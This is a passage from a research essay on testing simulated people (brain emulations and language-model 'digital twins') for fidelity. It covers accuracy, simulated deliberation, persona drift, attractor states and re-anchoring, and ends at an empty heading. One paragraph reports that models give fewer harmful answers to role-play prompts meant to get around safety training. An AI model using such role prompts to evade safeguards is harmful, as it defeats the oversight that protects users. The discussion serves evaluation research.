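The testers can record far more internal signals from an emulation than from a patient, but they have to know which ones matter. If Maia and McClelland are right that sweating and choice depend on separate connections, the copy could sweat exactly as Ruth does and still choose badly. It could also choose well without sweating, and the missing sweat response alone would not be a reason to reject it.

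To test the copy's conduct, the designers could give it a share of Ruth's cases for three months, with another lawyer checking its work, and record which cases it drops and how long it pursues the rest. Her colleagues and sons could rate its personality, as the families of the patients in Iowa did for Koenigs and colleagues, and should report improvements as well as faults. Among Vietnam veterans with head injuries, those with ventromedial damage had less depression than other veterans, particularly less sadness and guilt, so the designers should investigate if the copy is more cheerful than Ruth has been in years.

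Three months may also be too short. EVR's jobs, business and marriage failed one after another, but someone who watched him for only three months might have noticed only that he took a long time to choose a restaurant. Running the copy faster wouldn't shorten the test much, because the tenants, landlords and courts would still respond at their usual speed.

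## Comparing simulated people with their originals

Each test in Ruth's battery checks for a fault that somebody already suspects. Because Ruth is still alive, her testers can also use a more general method: ask her and her copy the same new questions separately, and compare the answers. The questions must be new to both, since the copy might otherwise repeat an answer it remembers from before the scan. As with the battery, the testers need to know how much Ruth's own answers vary, so they should ask her each question again a couple of weeks later.

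### When a bad extrapolation fails visibly

Yudkowsky relied on a similar comparison in 2004. Some people think humans make moral judgements using a power no machine could have. Yudkowsky replied that if they are right, the attempt to extrapolate people's wishes will fail "early, visibly, and harmlessly", because the AI will find that it can't predict human moral judgements.

That seems right for the case he describes, in which the AI can't model moral judgement at all, because it would visibly get ordinary questions wrong. Partial failures are harder to catch. A partial failure comes early only if the AI checks its predictions against living people before acting on them. It is visible only if it changes the answers to questions that someone asks, and changes them by more than the originals' own answers vary. It is harmless only if the AI then stops, instead of adjusting its model until it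 fits those questions. If an AI had modelled EVR as he was after his operation instead of before it, the error might have gone unnoticed for a long time, since his answers in a moral interview were as good as anyone's.

### Christiano's distinguisher

Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's 2016 account of faithful simulation, proposed testing simulations with an opponent instead of a fixed list of questions. One AI, the modeller, produces the simulation. Another, the distinguisher, sees the inputs and outputs of both the simulation and the original, and tries to tell which is which. The simulation is adequate if the distinguisher finds this hard. Christiano wanted the two AIs to be equally competent, presumably because a clever modeller could fool a weak distinguisher with a poor simulation. Researchers have trained image generators in much the same way.

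The proposal works well despite chaos, because the copy only needs to give the kind of answer Ruth might have given. Suppose Ruth says yes to 40% of a certain kind of dilemma and her copy says yes to 50%. A distinguisher given one answer does best by guessing "copy" for a yes and "Ruth" for a no, which is right 55% of the time. If it is given answers to 100 such dilemmas and guesses "copy" when at least 45 are yes, it is right about 84% of the time.

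Christiano said that the distinguisher must be able to learn to detect the relevant differences. He expected to consider this problem "probably easy if the agent is powerful and the difference is really important", and expected Yudkowsky to consider it, in Christiano's words, "way too hard to count on". He also suggested giving the distinguisher simulated measurements of the copied brain, but doubted that this would help much.

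Christiano's optimism depends on important differences also being noticeable. A copy might differ from Ruth only in its opinion of digital minds, which could matter enormously to an AI's goals but would rarely come up in her legal work. A powerful distinguisher would have an advantage over a questionnaire because it could guess that digital minds are worth asking about, but it can learn only from answers Ruth can supply. Suppose her second answers match her first 80% of the time, and the copy's answers match her first 78% of the time. If the matches are independent and nobody knows which questions to focus on, a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the gap would need about 6,500 questions. At five a day, that would take Ruth three and a half years. A ten-point gap would take about 290 questions. Christiano is therefore probably right about faults that affect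 a good share of everyday answers, but the view he attributes to Yudkowsky is safer for rare or subtle faults.

A distinguisher might also recognize the copy by differences that Ruth's specification allows, such as typing speed or favourite examples. Her testers would have to hide these clues, or ask the distinguisher how it recognized the copy and decide whether that difference matters.

Human judges can do a version of this today. *Who are you?* (2026) describes IMPersona, a system that imitates a person from their own messages and is judged by people who know that person. Ruth's sons could judge her copy. They would probably notice if it didn't sound like her, but they might have little idea how she would reason about a question she has never discussed at home.

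### The Columbia study of digital twins

Researchers can already run matched comparisons on digital twins. Most of the best evidence comes from a panel of 2,058 Americans, described in Toubia's *Twin-2K-500* (2025). Each spent about 2.4 hours, over four waves, answering 500 questions about personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and many other topics.

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited members of this panel back for 19 new studies on topics such as privacy, hiring algorithms, fairness and sharing false news. Altogether, 1,784 people took part. They registered 164 outcomes in advance, so the researchers couldn't choose afterwards which results to count. The researchers made each twin by giving the language model GPT-4.1 one person's earlier answers, then asked the twin the new questions in the form that person had seen.

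They measured accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the two answers) / (length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Even random answers score well above zero, because they are seldom at the opposite end of the scale. The researchers therefore also scored random answers, a model given no information about the person, and a model given only 14 demographic facts such as age, income and political party. The third column below shows how much of the distance from the random score to a perfect score each one covers. For the full twins this is (0.748 − 0.629) / (1 − 0.629), or about a third.

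| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Share of the way from random to perfect | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 32% | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 32% | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 28% | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0% | 0.001 |

More than two hours of personal answers improved accuracy very little, and the difference between the full twins and the demographic ones could easily be chance. The personal answers helped more with the correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question had twins who did too. But the correlation was still weak at 0.197, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence.

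Correlation can improve without accuracy improving. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of having no control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might both answer 3. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which is the right order, but each answer is still off by one point. So a twin may be of some use for predicting that Ruth will object to a policy more than her neighbour will, but of little use for predicting what she will say about it.

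Changing the model did not help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, a DeepSeek model and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the panel's data. The best result came from plain GPT-4.1 with less randomness in its answers, which raised the correlation to 0.232. Models released since then may do better. But part of the problem may be that two hours of survey answers contain little information about how someone will answer an unfamiliar question. The researchers also trained a conventional statistical method on the same 500 answers, plus up to 650 people's real answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29.

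### How the twins differ from people

The twins' answers were less varied than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full twin was on average 0.252 away from its own original, 0.175 away from the model that knew nothing about the person, and 0.132 away from the demographic twin. A twin of Ruth would probably answer more like a generic woman of her age, income and politics than like Ruth. Peng and colleagues treat these as separate distortions, calling the lack of variety "insufficient individuation" and the reliance on demographics "stereotyping".

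The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Yudkowsky's scheme combines everybody's extrapolated wishes, so a modelling method with this bias would represent some people's wishes less faithfully than others' before they were combined.

The twins' answers also differed from their originals' in consistent directions. The twins rated people as fairer and more trustworthy, and their answers showed more willingness to pay taxes for health care. They were also more favorable to algorithms that help decide whom to hire, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. They rated ideas as less creative because humans had produced them. These biases would be awkward in anyone helping to choose an AI's goals. If they come from the underlying language model, as the researchers suspect, every twin built on that model may share them,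 so averaging the twins' answers won't remove them.

Hyper-rationality is the distortion that matters most for simulated reflection. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to know it when their originals didn't. They showed better intuition for numbers and were more likely to choose what to watch online partly to influence later recommendations. They also failed to reproduce some well-known human inconsistencies. For instance, many people like a product more when a slightly worse version is offered alongside it, but the twins did not.

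The twins came out more rational than their originals, although nobody decided to make them so and the researchers had given each one its original's results on 85 questions testing cognitive ability. A copy of Ruth that started out improved might appeal to someone who wants idealized, wiser versions of people, but it would fail the first comparison in her specification, and it might have reached its better answers by leaving out whatever made her hesitate.

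The hyper-rationality also depended on whether the test was likely to be in the model's training data. People tend to stay with an option already selected for them. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment and not at all in a new one, probably because the model had been trained on published papers that report how people behave in the classic version. A tester who used only famous experiments would have wrongly concluded that the twins shared this human weakness, so testers need new questions.

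Such faults are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments. The actual effect on humans was within the margin of error of the group's predictions in all five, but the effect on twins was outside it in three.

### Why earlier studies reported 85% and 88%

Two earlier studies sound much more encouraging. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) tested twins based on two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. It reported that the twins were 85% as accurate as the people themselves on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The figure for twins built from Toubia's panel was 88%.

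Both figures are ratios. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that 85% means the simulations were 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers two weeks later. Toubia's twins had a raw accuracy of about 72%, and dividing that by 88% implies that people matched themselves about 82% of the time. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) reports raw figures: twins that drew on surveys as well as interviews matched their originals 72.8% of the time, while the people matched themselves 79.5% of the time.

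Dividing by people's own consistency is sensible, since no twin could be expected to do better, but the ratio still gives credit for answers that anyone would get right. Nobody has measured how consistently people answer the Columbia study's questions. If they matched themselves 82% of the time there too, the full twins' relative accuracy would be 0.748/0.82, or 91%, slightly better than that of the twins in the earlier studies. The model that knew nothing about the person would score 90%, and random answers 77%.

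The 2024 study compared its interview-based twins with twins based on demographics, which scored about 70%, so the interviews seem to have added something. But results varied widely between questions. In one analysis, the twins matched 89% of answers about family circumstances at the age of 16, but only 33% of answers about spending on space exploration. A two-hour interview about someone's life may well have covered those family circumstances. Peng and colleagues complain that nobody outside the project can tell how much of the survey the interviews had already covered, because the transcripts aren't public.

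The 2024 study reported much higher correlations for another reason. It calculated them across questions for each person, whereas the Columbia study calculated them across people for each question. A twin can score well on the first measure by predicting that nearly everyone rates honesty above wealth, but to score well on the second it has to predict who rates honesty lower than most people do.

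For Ruth, the testers could combine the useful parts of both approaches by including a stranger, such as another housing lawyer of her age, and calculating

individual fidelity = (copy's match − stranger's match) / (Ruth's match with herself − stranger's match)

If Ruth matches herself on 80% of the questions, the stranger matches her on 70%, and the copy matches her on 78%, then the copy has 8 of the 10 percentage points that separate Ruth from the stranger, or 80%. On this measure, the Columbia twins score about 3% when the demographic twins are used as the strangers and consistency is again assumed to be 82%.

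### What the twins did well

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran four studies with several newer models to find out which tasks twins do better. The twins reproduced each person's pattern of high and low answers fairly well, but they again did badly at reproducing differences between people on single questions. For about half of the tasks taken from Toubia's panel, the correlation across people was no better than chance.

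The twins did best on personality. Twins with rich information about their originals predicted answers to a standard personality questionnaire much better than demographic twins did, and they also recovered how personality traits relate to other characteristics. The relevance of the information mattered more than the amount, since twins with only the answers that bore on personality did nearly as well as twins with everything. That is encouraging for Ruth's testers, who could collect plenty of material on her moral views. But a twin could reach a similar score to its original on a trait such as openness through a different combination of answers, so a similar score didn't mean that the trait had the same make-up in both.

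In free writing, richer information brought the twins' English texts closer to the originals' in content but not in style. People mentioned specific names and places more often than their twins did. These comparisons should use free writing more, because it can reveal reasons and unexpected opinions that a list of options hides. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that used language models to simulate people and found that only 11 included any open text. Ruth's testers should ask both her and the copy whether they would take a case and why.

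Zhang and Ma also found hyper-rationality. They tested 16 effects that Toubia's human participants had shown, most of them common errors of judgement. The twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of them, depending on the model. One result is close to the moral dilemmas in Ruth's battery. Many people would rather risk harm by doing nothing than cause a smaller harm by acting. In a vaccine scenario, roughly 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins refused it across five models. Even if the people who refuse are wrong, a group of twins asked to deliberate about the difference between causing harm and allowing it would start with almost nobody on one side.

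The twins also did poorly at answering from a particular point in time. Zhang and Ma used surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic and gave the models the date and recent events. The models mostly recognized the information, but their predictions hardly improved. The originals had answered without knowing how the pandemic would go, and a model trained on accounts of the whole pandemic may be unable to reproduce that uncertainty.

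### Comparing deliberations

These studies all compare single answers, but a reflector has to think for a long time, hear arguments and change its mind for good reasons. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares a simulated deliberation with a real one. In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel answered a survey at the start, again after receiving information from both sides, and again after three days of discussion.

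The researchers built 498 agents from the records of first-survey respondents, chosen to match the panel's mix of sex, age and initial opinion. Each agent received one person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. It answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, then joined a group of six for three rounds of debate. In a control condition, the same agents spoke for three rounds but saw only their own earlier remarks. The researchers ran everything on six language models. The table gives the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a side.

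| | At the start | After information | After debate | After speaking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

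After the information stage, the real panel moved slightly towards resuming construction, while five of the six simulated panels moved away from it. After the debate, all six simulated panels had a majority for halting construction. The results were similar when the agents had only talked to themselves.

All the models had information that the real panel had recommended resuming, which might have interfered with the simulation. Giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than two points closer to the real result.

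Jang and colleagues measured changes of mind more closely in a separate set of debates on environmental and family policy, using invented rather than real citizens. Depending on the model, between 41% and 50% of agents changed sides during a debate, and between 39% and 44% did when they couldn't see one another's arguments. Most of the movement happened without influence from other agents. They did have some influence, since for most models a group's final positions differed slightly more between a run with debate and a run without it than between two runs without it.

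The transcripts showed no sign of this. The agents were respectful, replied to one another more in each round, and nearly doubled the number of reasons they gave. But two other language models, used as judges, rated the reasoning in the monologues at least as highly, and on most measures they scored debates in which nobody changed sides as well as or better than the others. Reading the transcripts would therefore have been a poor way to check whether the agents were deliberating well.

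Agents can change their minds for reasons unrelated to reflection. When researchers asked the agents the same question again, with no discussion, 5% to 30% of their answers changed. Telling an agent in one line which side it was on reduced the share who changed sides from 40–49% to 0–15%. In another test, the researchers showed each nuclear agent the same argument against its position with different labels. When the label attributed the argument to the agent's own last turn, 81% to 93% switched sides, compared with 10% to 57% when it named another participant. People are also swayed by who is speaking, but an agent that reverses its position because it apparently did so a moment ago isn't weighing the argument.

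Ruth's testers therefore need to compare what changes her mind with what changes the copy's, using time alone as a control for each. Suppose the copy changes its answer after 45% of conversations with a colleague and after 42% of equally long periods alone, while Ruth changes hers after 10% of the conversations and 2% of the periods alone. The colleague accounts for only three percentage points of the copy's changes but eight of Ruth's, even though the copy changes its answer far more often. The testers could then give both of them some good arguments and some with a hidden flaw. If the copy is faithful, the arguments that move Ruth should generally move it as well.

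The Korean study's weaknesses make it a harsh test. Each agent was given only five facts about the person it simulated, so its wrong starting opinions are not very surprising. Three rounds of short remarks are a poor substitute for three days with experts and moderators, and the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Because the organizers never released individual responses to the later surveys, Jang and colleagues could compare only the totals, not check whether any agent changed its mind when its original did. These weaknesses don't make changing sides evidence of reflection, since the agents changed sides readily despite them.

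### What the living original can check

Matched comparison works only for questions the original can answer now. Ruth can say whether she would appeal against an eviction, but not what she would think about the rights of digital minds after five centuries of study.

Showing Ruth her copy's distant conclusions wouldn't solve this. Yudkowsky imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have doubted that abolition was a good idea if it led there. Their horror would have been poor evidence that anything had gone wrong. If Ruth is appalled by one of her copy's conclusions, the copy may have lost part of her, or it may have understood something she hasn't yet.

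The testers can extend the range a little by letting Ruth learn. She and her copy could spend three months reading the same books about animal minds and discussing them with the same people, then answer the same questions. That would test actual reflection, including whether the books changed both their minds. It couldn't rule out a fault that builds up too slowly to notice in three months. It would also change Ruth, so she couldn't serve as an untouched original for the next comparison on that subject.

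For questions the original person cannot learn enough to answer, testers have to assume that a copy which matches her on the questions she can answer will also match her on the rest. The twins give reason to doubt that assumption, since they did well in a famous experiment on default options but failed in a new one. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) recommends establishing whether twins can stand in for people separately for each quantity a researcher wants to estimate. No one can do that for a question that has no human answers yet, and Yudkowsky's prediction of a visible failure is least reliable for these questions.

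### From twins to emulations

The 0.20 correlation is not a forecast for emulations, because some of the twins' faults arise when the language model fills gaps with what it learned from other people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin "by design a lossy representation" because no set of answers fully captures a person. An emulation would start from the person's own brain. It would have no store of other people's opinions to fill gaps with, and it would know the number of countries in Africa only if the person did.

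But emulators also have to fill gaps. If a scan doesn't show how strong Ruth's synapses are, the designers may use typical values from other brains, as the makers of the simulated worm did for most of its neurons. Her copy might then be more like the average person than she is, for much the same reason that twins are. The software that speaks for the copy could have the same effect if its makers trained it on other people's writing. Testers could check whether copies of different people resemble one another more than the people themselves do.

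The findings are more directly relevant to Yudkowsky's other option, in which an AI predicts what people would conclude without emulating them. Like a twin, such an AI would combine some information about Ruth with extensive knowledge of everyone else. A much more capable AI would presumably make better use of both. It might also be much more rational than Ruth, and it would have to predict her mistakes, including those she would never outgrow, without correcting them for her.

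## Measuring drift over a long deliberation

Ruth's copy could match her on every question for its first three months and still fail years later. Each step of a deliberation starts from the state the previous step produced, so small losses accumulate. Designers do most of their testing on the first day, before there is any loss to detect.

### How a small loss compounds

If every step keeps a fraction r of some disposition, the fraction left after n steps is rⁿ. The table shows how much of the copy's concern for strangers remains if each step keeps 99.9% of it.

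| Steps | Concern left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

Any two neighbouring steps look the same. If the testers' measurements scatter by 10% and they accept the same risks of error as in the synapse example, they would need about 157,000 measurements of each step to detect the change from one to the next. They would need about 18 of each to detect the change between the start and step 100, and by step 1,000 one of each would be enough. The designers should therefore save the copy's state on the first day and compare later states with that one, not with the previous day's.

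If a step is a day of thought, five centuries contain about 182,500 steps. To finish with 90% of its original concern, the copy would have to keep 99.99994% of the previous day's concern each day.

These figures assume that the losses all go in the same direction, like the serotonin bias across synapses. If each step were equally likely to add or remove 0.1%, the typical change after 1,000 steps would be only about 3%. The figures also assume that nothing restores what is lost. In Ruth's own life something usually does, because her sons complain when she becomes cold, and each new client reminds her why she took up the work. If reminders like these restored 1% of the missing concern at each step, the copy's concern would level off at about 91%.

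### Conversations that end in the same place

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports a striking case of drift. Researchers connected two instances of the model and let them talk about anything. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the conversations recalls that basically all of them went the same way. They turned almost at once to consciousness and philosophy, then to spirals of gratitude, and finally to something like spiritual bliss. In a passage that Nautilus reprints, Anthropic called this "a remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state". An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many different starting points.

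The effect depended on the set-up. In the same passage, Anthropic reports that instances that could end the conversation usually did so after about seven turns, when they had reached gratitude but not bliss. When the company gave the model a task or a role, about 13% of conversations reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes a later test, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model and varied opening instructions. Opus 4 discussed consciousness more than any other topic, but in only about 35% of conversations, compared with about 72% for Sonnet 4. Opus 4.6 most often discussed performativity, and Haiku 4.5 the conversation itself. Topic counts don't show how many conversations ended in bliss, so these figures don't contradict the first report. They suggest that where a conversation drifts depends on how Anthropic trained the particular model.

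One explanation is that small biases compound. Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) compares the conversations to a game of Chinese whispers played with AI art, in which each picture is based on the last. The game usually ends in grotesque racial caricature, because a bias too small to notice in one picture grows over many. Similarly, each instance of Claude might respond slightly more warmly than the other just did.

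Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in conversations with a set topic. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one agent supporting a statement and the other opposing it. When both agents were the same model, the debates started out similar across models, then diverged as each model moved towards its own style regardless of topic. Claude Haiku talked about the conversation itself, Nemotron agreed with nearly everything, and Grok kept arguing. The pattern remained when both agents had a neutral role, and repeated runs ended similarly.

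Ko and Geiping also offer a separation score, which divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies. Every model scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and they take any score above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But if spread means the average squared distance from the centre, as it does in their paper, the score works out as

score = 1 + (other model's spread + squared distance between the two centres) / own spread

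The score therefore exceeds 1 even when the two centres coincide, and equals 2 if the spreads are also the same. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The differences in manner and the repeated runs are better evidence than the score.

The agents' opinions followed a different pattern from their manner of speaking. The agents filled in a questionnaire after every turn, and in the neutral discussions each model settled at its own level of support without becoming steadily more extreme. A reflector might therefore fall into a habitual way of talking while its verdicts remain stable, so testers should measure the two separately.

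Attractors also make agreement harder to interpret. If a hundred copies of Ruth reach the same conclusion, good arguments may have convinced them all, or the copying method may have given them all the same attractor. Yudkowsky's scheme looks for strong agreement among extrapolated people, so it could mistake a shared attractor for the effect of good arguments. The designers could have some copies study animal minds and others study inheritance tax. If both groups end up preoccupied with the same theme, the subjects they studied probably didn't lead them to it.

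### Drift in personas and values

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift using models' internal activations. They had three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and compared the activations with those from the models' ordinary role as a helpful assistant. The difference gave them a direction for measuring how far a model had moved from that role. They then had other AI systems play the user in four domains, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each domain. The models stayed close to the assistant role when helping with code or writing, but moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

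That finding is awkward for simulated reflection, which consists largely of philosophy. But Lu and colleagues found little sign of compounding. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model was mostly responding to what the user had just said, much as Ruth is solemn at a funeral and cheerful at a party the next day. (The user's messages had themselves developed over the conversation, so the earlier turns may still have mattered indirectly.)

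In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) found little drift in their agents' values. They built 1,238 agents from real respondents to the World Values Survey, giving each a background and a position on two scales, from traditional to secular and from concern with survival to self-expression. The agents discussed topics such as trade unions and the retirement age, in about six conversations each, and carried a summary of each discussion into the next. Another model judged which values they expressed. On the strict measure, 1.9% to 6.4% of agents drifted, depending on the model. In a smaller run that left out the agents' backgrounds, as many as 8.5% drifted.

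The main reason for caution about Atif and colleagues' results is that between 55% and 68% of the personas failed to express their assigned values clearly from the beginning. They took the first two conversations as the starting point, so a persona that lost its values during those two counted as a bad start, not as drift. They then compared that starting point with the persona's whole history, including the same two conversations. For a persona with six conversations, the starting point made up a third of the history it was compared with, which would tend to hide change.

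Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, followed much longer interactions. They collected 57 real sessions, mostly programming. At many points, they asked a question such as "What's your favorite programming language?" in a copy of the conversation, then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect what followed. They compared the answers with those the model gave after meaningless filler of the same length. In one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models became less like a standard assistant by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. For instance, they stated preferences they would normally deny having.

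The shift appeared early and did not grow. A shuffled session, or one from someone else's unrelated project, produced a similar shift, so the session's particular events had not caused it. The size of the effect is also doubtful. When Ding and colleagues had five families of AI judges score answers from across the 57 sessions, the judges disagreed about whether the average shift was towards the assistant or away from it.

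### Why the results differ

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) found far more drift than Atif and colleagues did. They had four models play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Four AI judges rated the student's visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. In conversations without reminders of the persona, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 in 28 turns.

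| Study | Length | What the researchers tracked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and Geiping | 20 turns | Manner of debating, and opinions | Each model moved towards its own manner; opinions followed no single pattern |
| Lu and colleagues | Up to 15 turns | Distance from the assistant role, in activations | Large in therapy and philosophy, slight in coding and writing |
| Atif and colleagues | About 6 conversations | Values expressed in discussion | 1.9% to 6.4% of personas drifted |
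| Ding and colleagues | Up to 9,643 steps | Answers to fixed personal questions | Early shift that did not grow |
| Leins and colleagues, no reminders | 28 turns | Visible symptoms of ADHD | Average score fell by almost three-quarters |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the teams measuring different things. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still described their persona correctly when asked, while their unprompted behaviour moved away from it. EVR, the patient who knew what he ought to do but didn't do it, had a similar gap. The teams also differed in how often they reminded agents of their persona. Atif and colleagues' agents started each short conversation afresh with their persona and a summary, whereas the simulated ADHD students had one description at the top of a growing conversation. Real students, too, might mention fewer symptoms towards the end of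 a chat. Leins and colleagues had no human comparison, so part of the fall in symptom mentions may not be a loss of fidelity.

None of the shorter studies could have detected the slow loss in the first table. An agent that keeps 99.9% of a disposition each turn would still have 97% of it after 28 turns. At the same rate, almost nothing would have remained by the end of Ding and colleagues' longest session, but they saw no such decline.

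This is only slightly reassuring about emulations. A language model's parameters don't change while it talks, so any drift during a conversation depends on the text in the model's context, and starting a new conversation removes it. An emulation learns by changing its simulated synapses, so a loss could persist after the copy had forgotten the conversation that caused it, and build up without leaving any trace in the record. The bliss attractor may not occur in emulations, since it presumably comes partly from training that rewards agreeable assistants, and Ruth has had no such training. The experimental designs are more useful to her testers than the drift rates. The testers can save the copy's state, question a branch, and compare the result with a control history, as Ding and colleagues did.

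### Telling drift from learning

All these studies treat movement away from the start as the thing to detect. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, give the plainest version. They asked simulated clients about their concerns, emotions and motives before a conversation, repeated the questions during it, and defined

drift = 1 − similarity between the first answer and the later one

That makes sense for a character who is supposed to stay the same, but Ruth's copy is supposed to reflect. If it thought about animal minds for ten years without changing any answer, it would get a perfect score of zero even though it had wasted the ten years. The testers need to know why an answer changed, which they can't learn from distance alone.

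They could run several copies from one saved state, with the same books and the same questions. If twelve of twenty decide that digital minds deserve a vote and eight decide they don't, the verdict depends partly on accident, and nobody should present either answer as what Ruth would conclude. But if all twenty agree, they may share a fault or an attractor. Disagreement doesn't prove there is a fault, because the living Ruth might also have reached either answer.

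A more direct comparison uses a second copy that isn't given the arguments. Suppose the first copy's concern for strangers falls from 100 to 80 during a year of reading about digital minds, while a second copy from the same saved state spends the year studying astronomy and falls to 85. Then 15 of the 20 points apparently had nothing to do with the reading. But the second copy can still come up with arguments of its own. It may spend its evenings thinking about digital minds anyway, or may decide after a year of studying galaxies that human troubles are small.

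The testers could also keep the arguments the same and change something that shouldn't matter. Luo and Laban changed only how the record of a conversation identified the speakers, so that each agent saw its own lines as its own and the rest as its partner's. Drift fell in all three models they tested, so some of the original drift had come from confusion about who had said what. The simulated Korean citizens seemed similarly confused when they changed sides because an opposing argument carried their own name. The testers could also reorder the arguments, since a copy that always sides with whatever it read last is not weighing them. But order can matter for good reasons. For example, someone who reads a reply before the original argument may not understand either.

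Fixed questions are more informative if the testers include some that the deliberation shouldn't affect. While the copy studies digital minds, they can ask a branch of it every month whether it would drop an eviction case that had become tedious. If that answer changes, something other than the reading may be responsible. But moral views are connected, so a good argument about whose suffering counts might properly change how the copy treats a tenant. Two scorers can also read the same answers differently, as Ding and colleagues' judges did.

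Ruth herself could read the record and mark the step at which she stops being persuaded. This is the only one of these checks that uses her own judgement of the reasons, but she can't read five centuries of thought. If the crucial mistake is in one of 1,000 steps and she reads 100 at random, she has a 10% chance of seeing it. Even if she read every step, she would miss drift that compounds, since each step would differ from the last by less than she could notice, and by the end her own views might have shifted too. She may also find the copy's stated reasons convincing even if its views changed mainly because an emotion was fading.

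The checks fail in different ways, so the testers should consider their results together. They should worry most about a change that also appears in the astronomy run and that Ruth can't trace to any argument in the record. A change is probably learning if it appears only when the copy has heard the arguments, still appears when they are reordered, and makes sense to Ruth when she reads them.

### Returning the copy to its starting point

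Designers can counteract drift as well as measure it. One method is re-anchoring, which means returning a simulated person, at intervals or continuously, to the character it started with. For a language model, this can be as simple as repeating the persona description.

Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder, and no reminder, across 1,200 conversations. Repeating the full description slowed the later decline in the student's symptoms by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. The best method slowed it by 87%. It used a separate model to compare the student's recent symptom ratings with the first ones and write an instruction about whatever had changed. Waiting for signs of drift before intervening worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule.

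None of the methods stopped the drift. The 87% figure also excludes the early part of the conversation, before any reminder could take effect. Over the whole conversation, the best group still fell from 26.6 to 18.9, a loss about 61% smaller than in the group without reminders. The instructions also drew on the same 18 symptoms that the judges later scored, so the models may have learned to display those symptoms without playing the student any better. Leins and colleagues warn that "stability is not validity", because their method holds a persona to its first ratings even if those were wrong. Most of Atif and colleagues' personas were wrong at the start, and re-anchoring them to their first conversations would have kept them wrong.

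Ding and colleagues restored the assistant's manner almost completely with one short exchange. But the exchange included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, and the questions that followed were partly about its preferences. It would be an equally poor test to tell Ruth's copy that it cares about tenants and then ask whether it does. The exchange also raised the scores of models that had hardly drifted, so Ding and colleagues concluded that it was a general reset and not a cure for drift.

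Lu and colleagues pushed a model's activations back to a fixed limit whenever the model moved too far from the assistant role. Models then gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts that use a role to get around safety training, and their scores on four tests of ability did not fall.

A limit like that applies equally to good and bad departures. In the earlier arithmetic, a pull that restores 1% of the gap at every step keeps the copy's concern for strangers at 91%, when it would otherwise vanish. But if the same pull acts on all the copy's views, and a good argument changes its view of animal minds, only 37% of that change is left after 100 steps, and less than 1% after 500. The copy would have to keep convincing itself of everything it learned.

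Designers can reduce this drawback by anchoring only what Ruth's specification says must match, such as her concern for strangers, and leaving her opinions free to change. That is much better than anchoring everything, but it still stops good arguments, as well as faults, from changing the anchored features. Ruth might decide after long thought that her anger on behalf of tenants had often harmed them, and a copy with that anger anchored could never act on the discovery. At the least, the copy should be able to argue for removing an anchor, and the living Ruth should decide whether to allow it.

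### Isolation, speed and age

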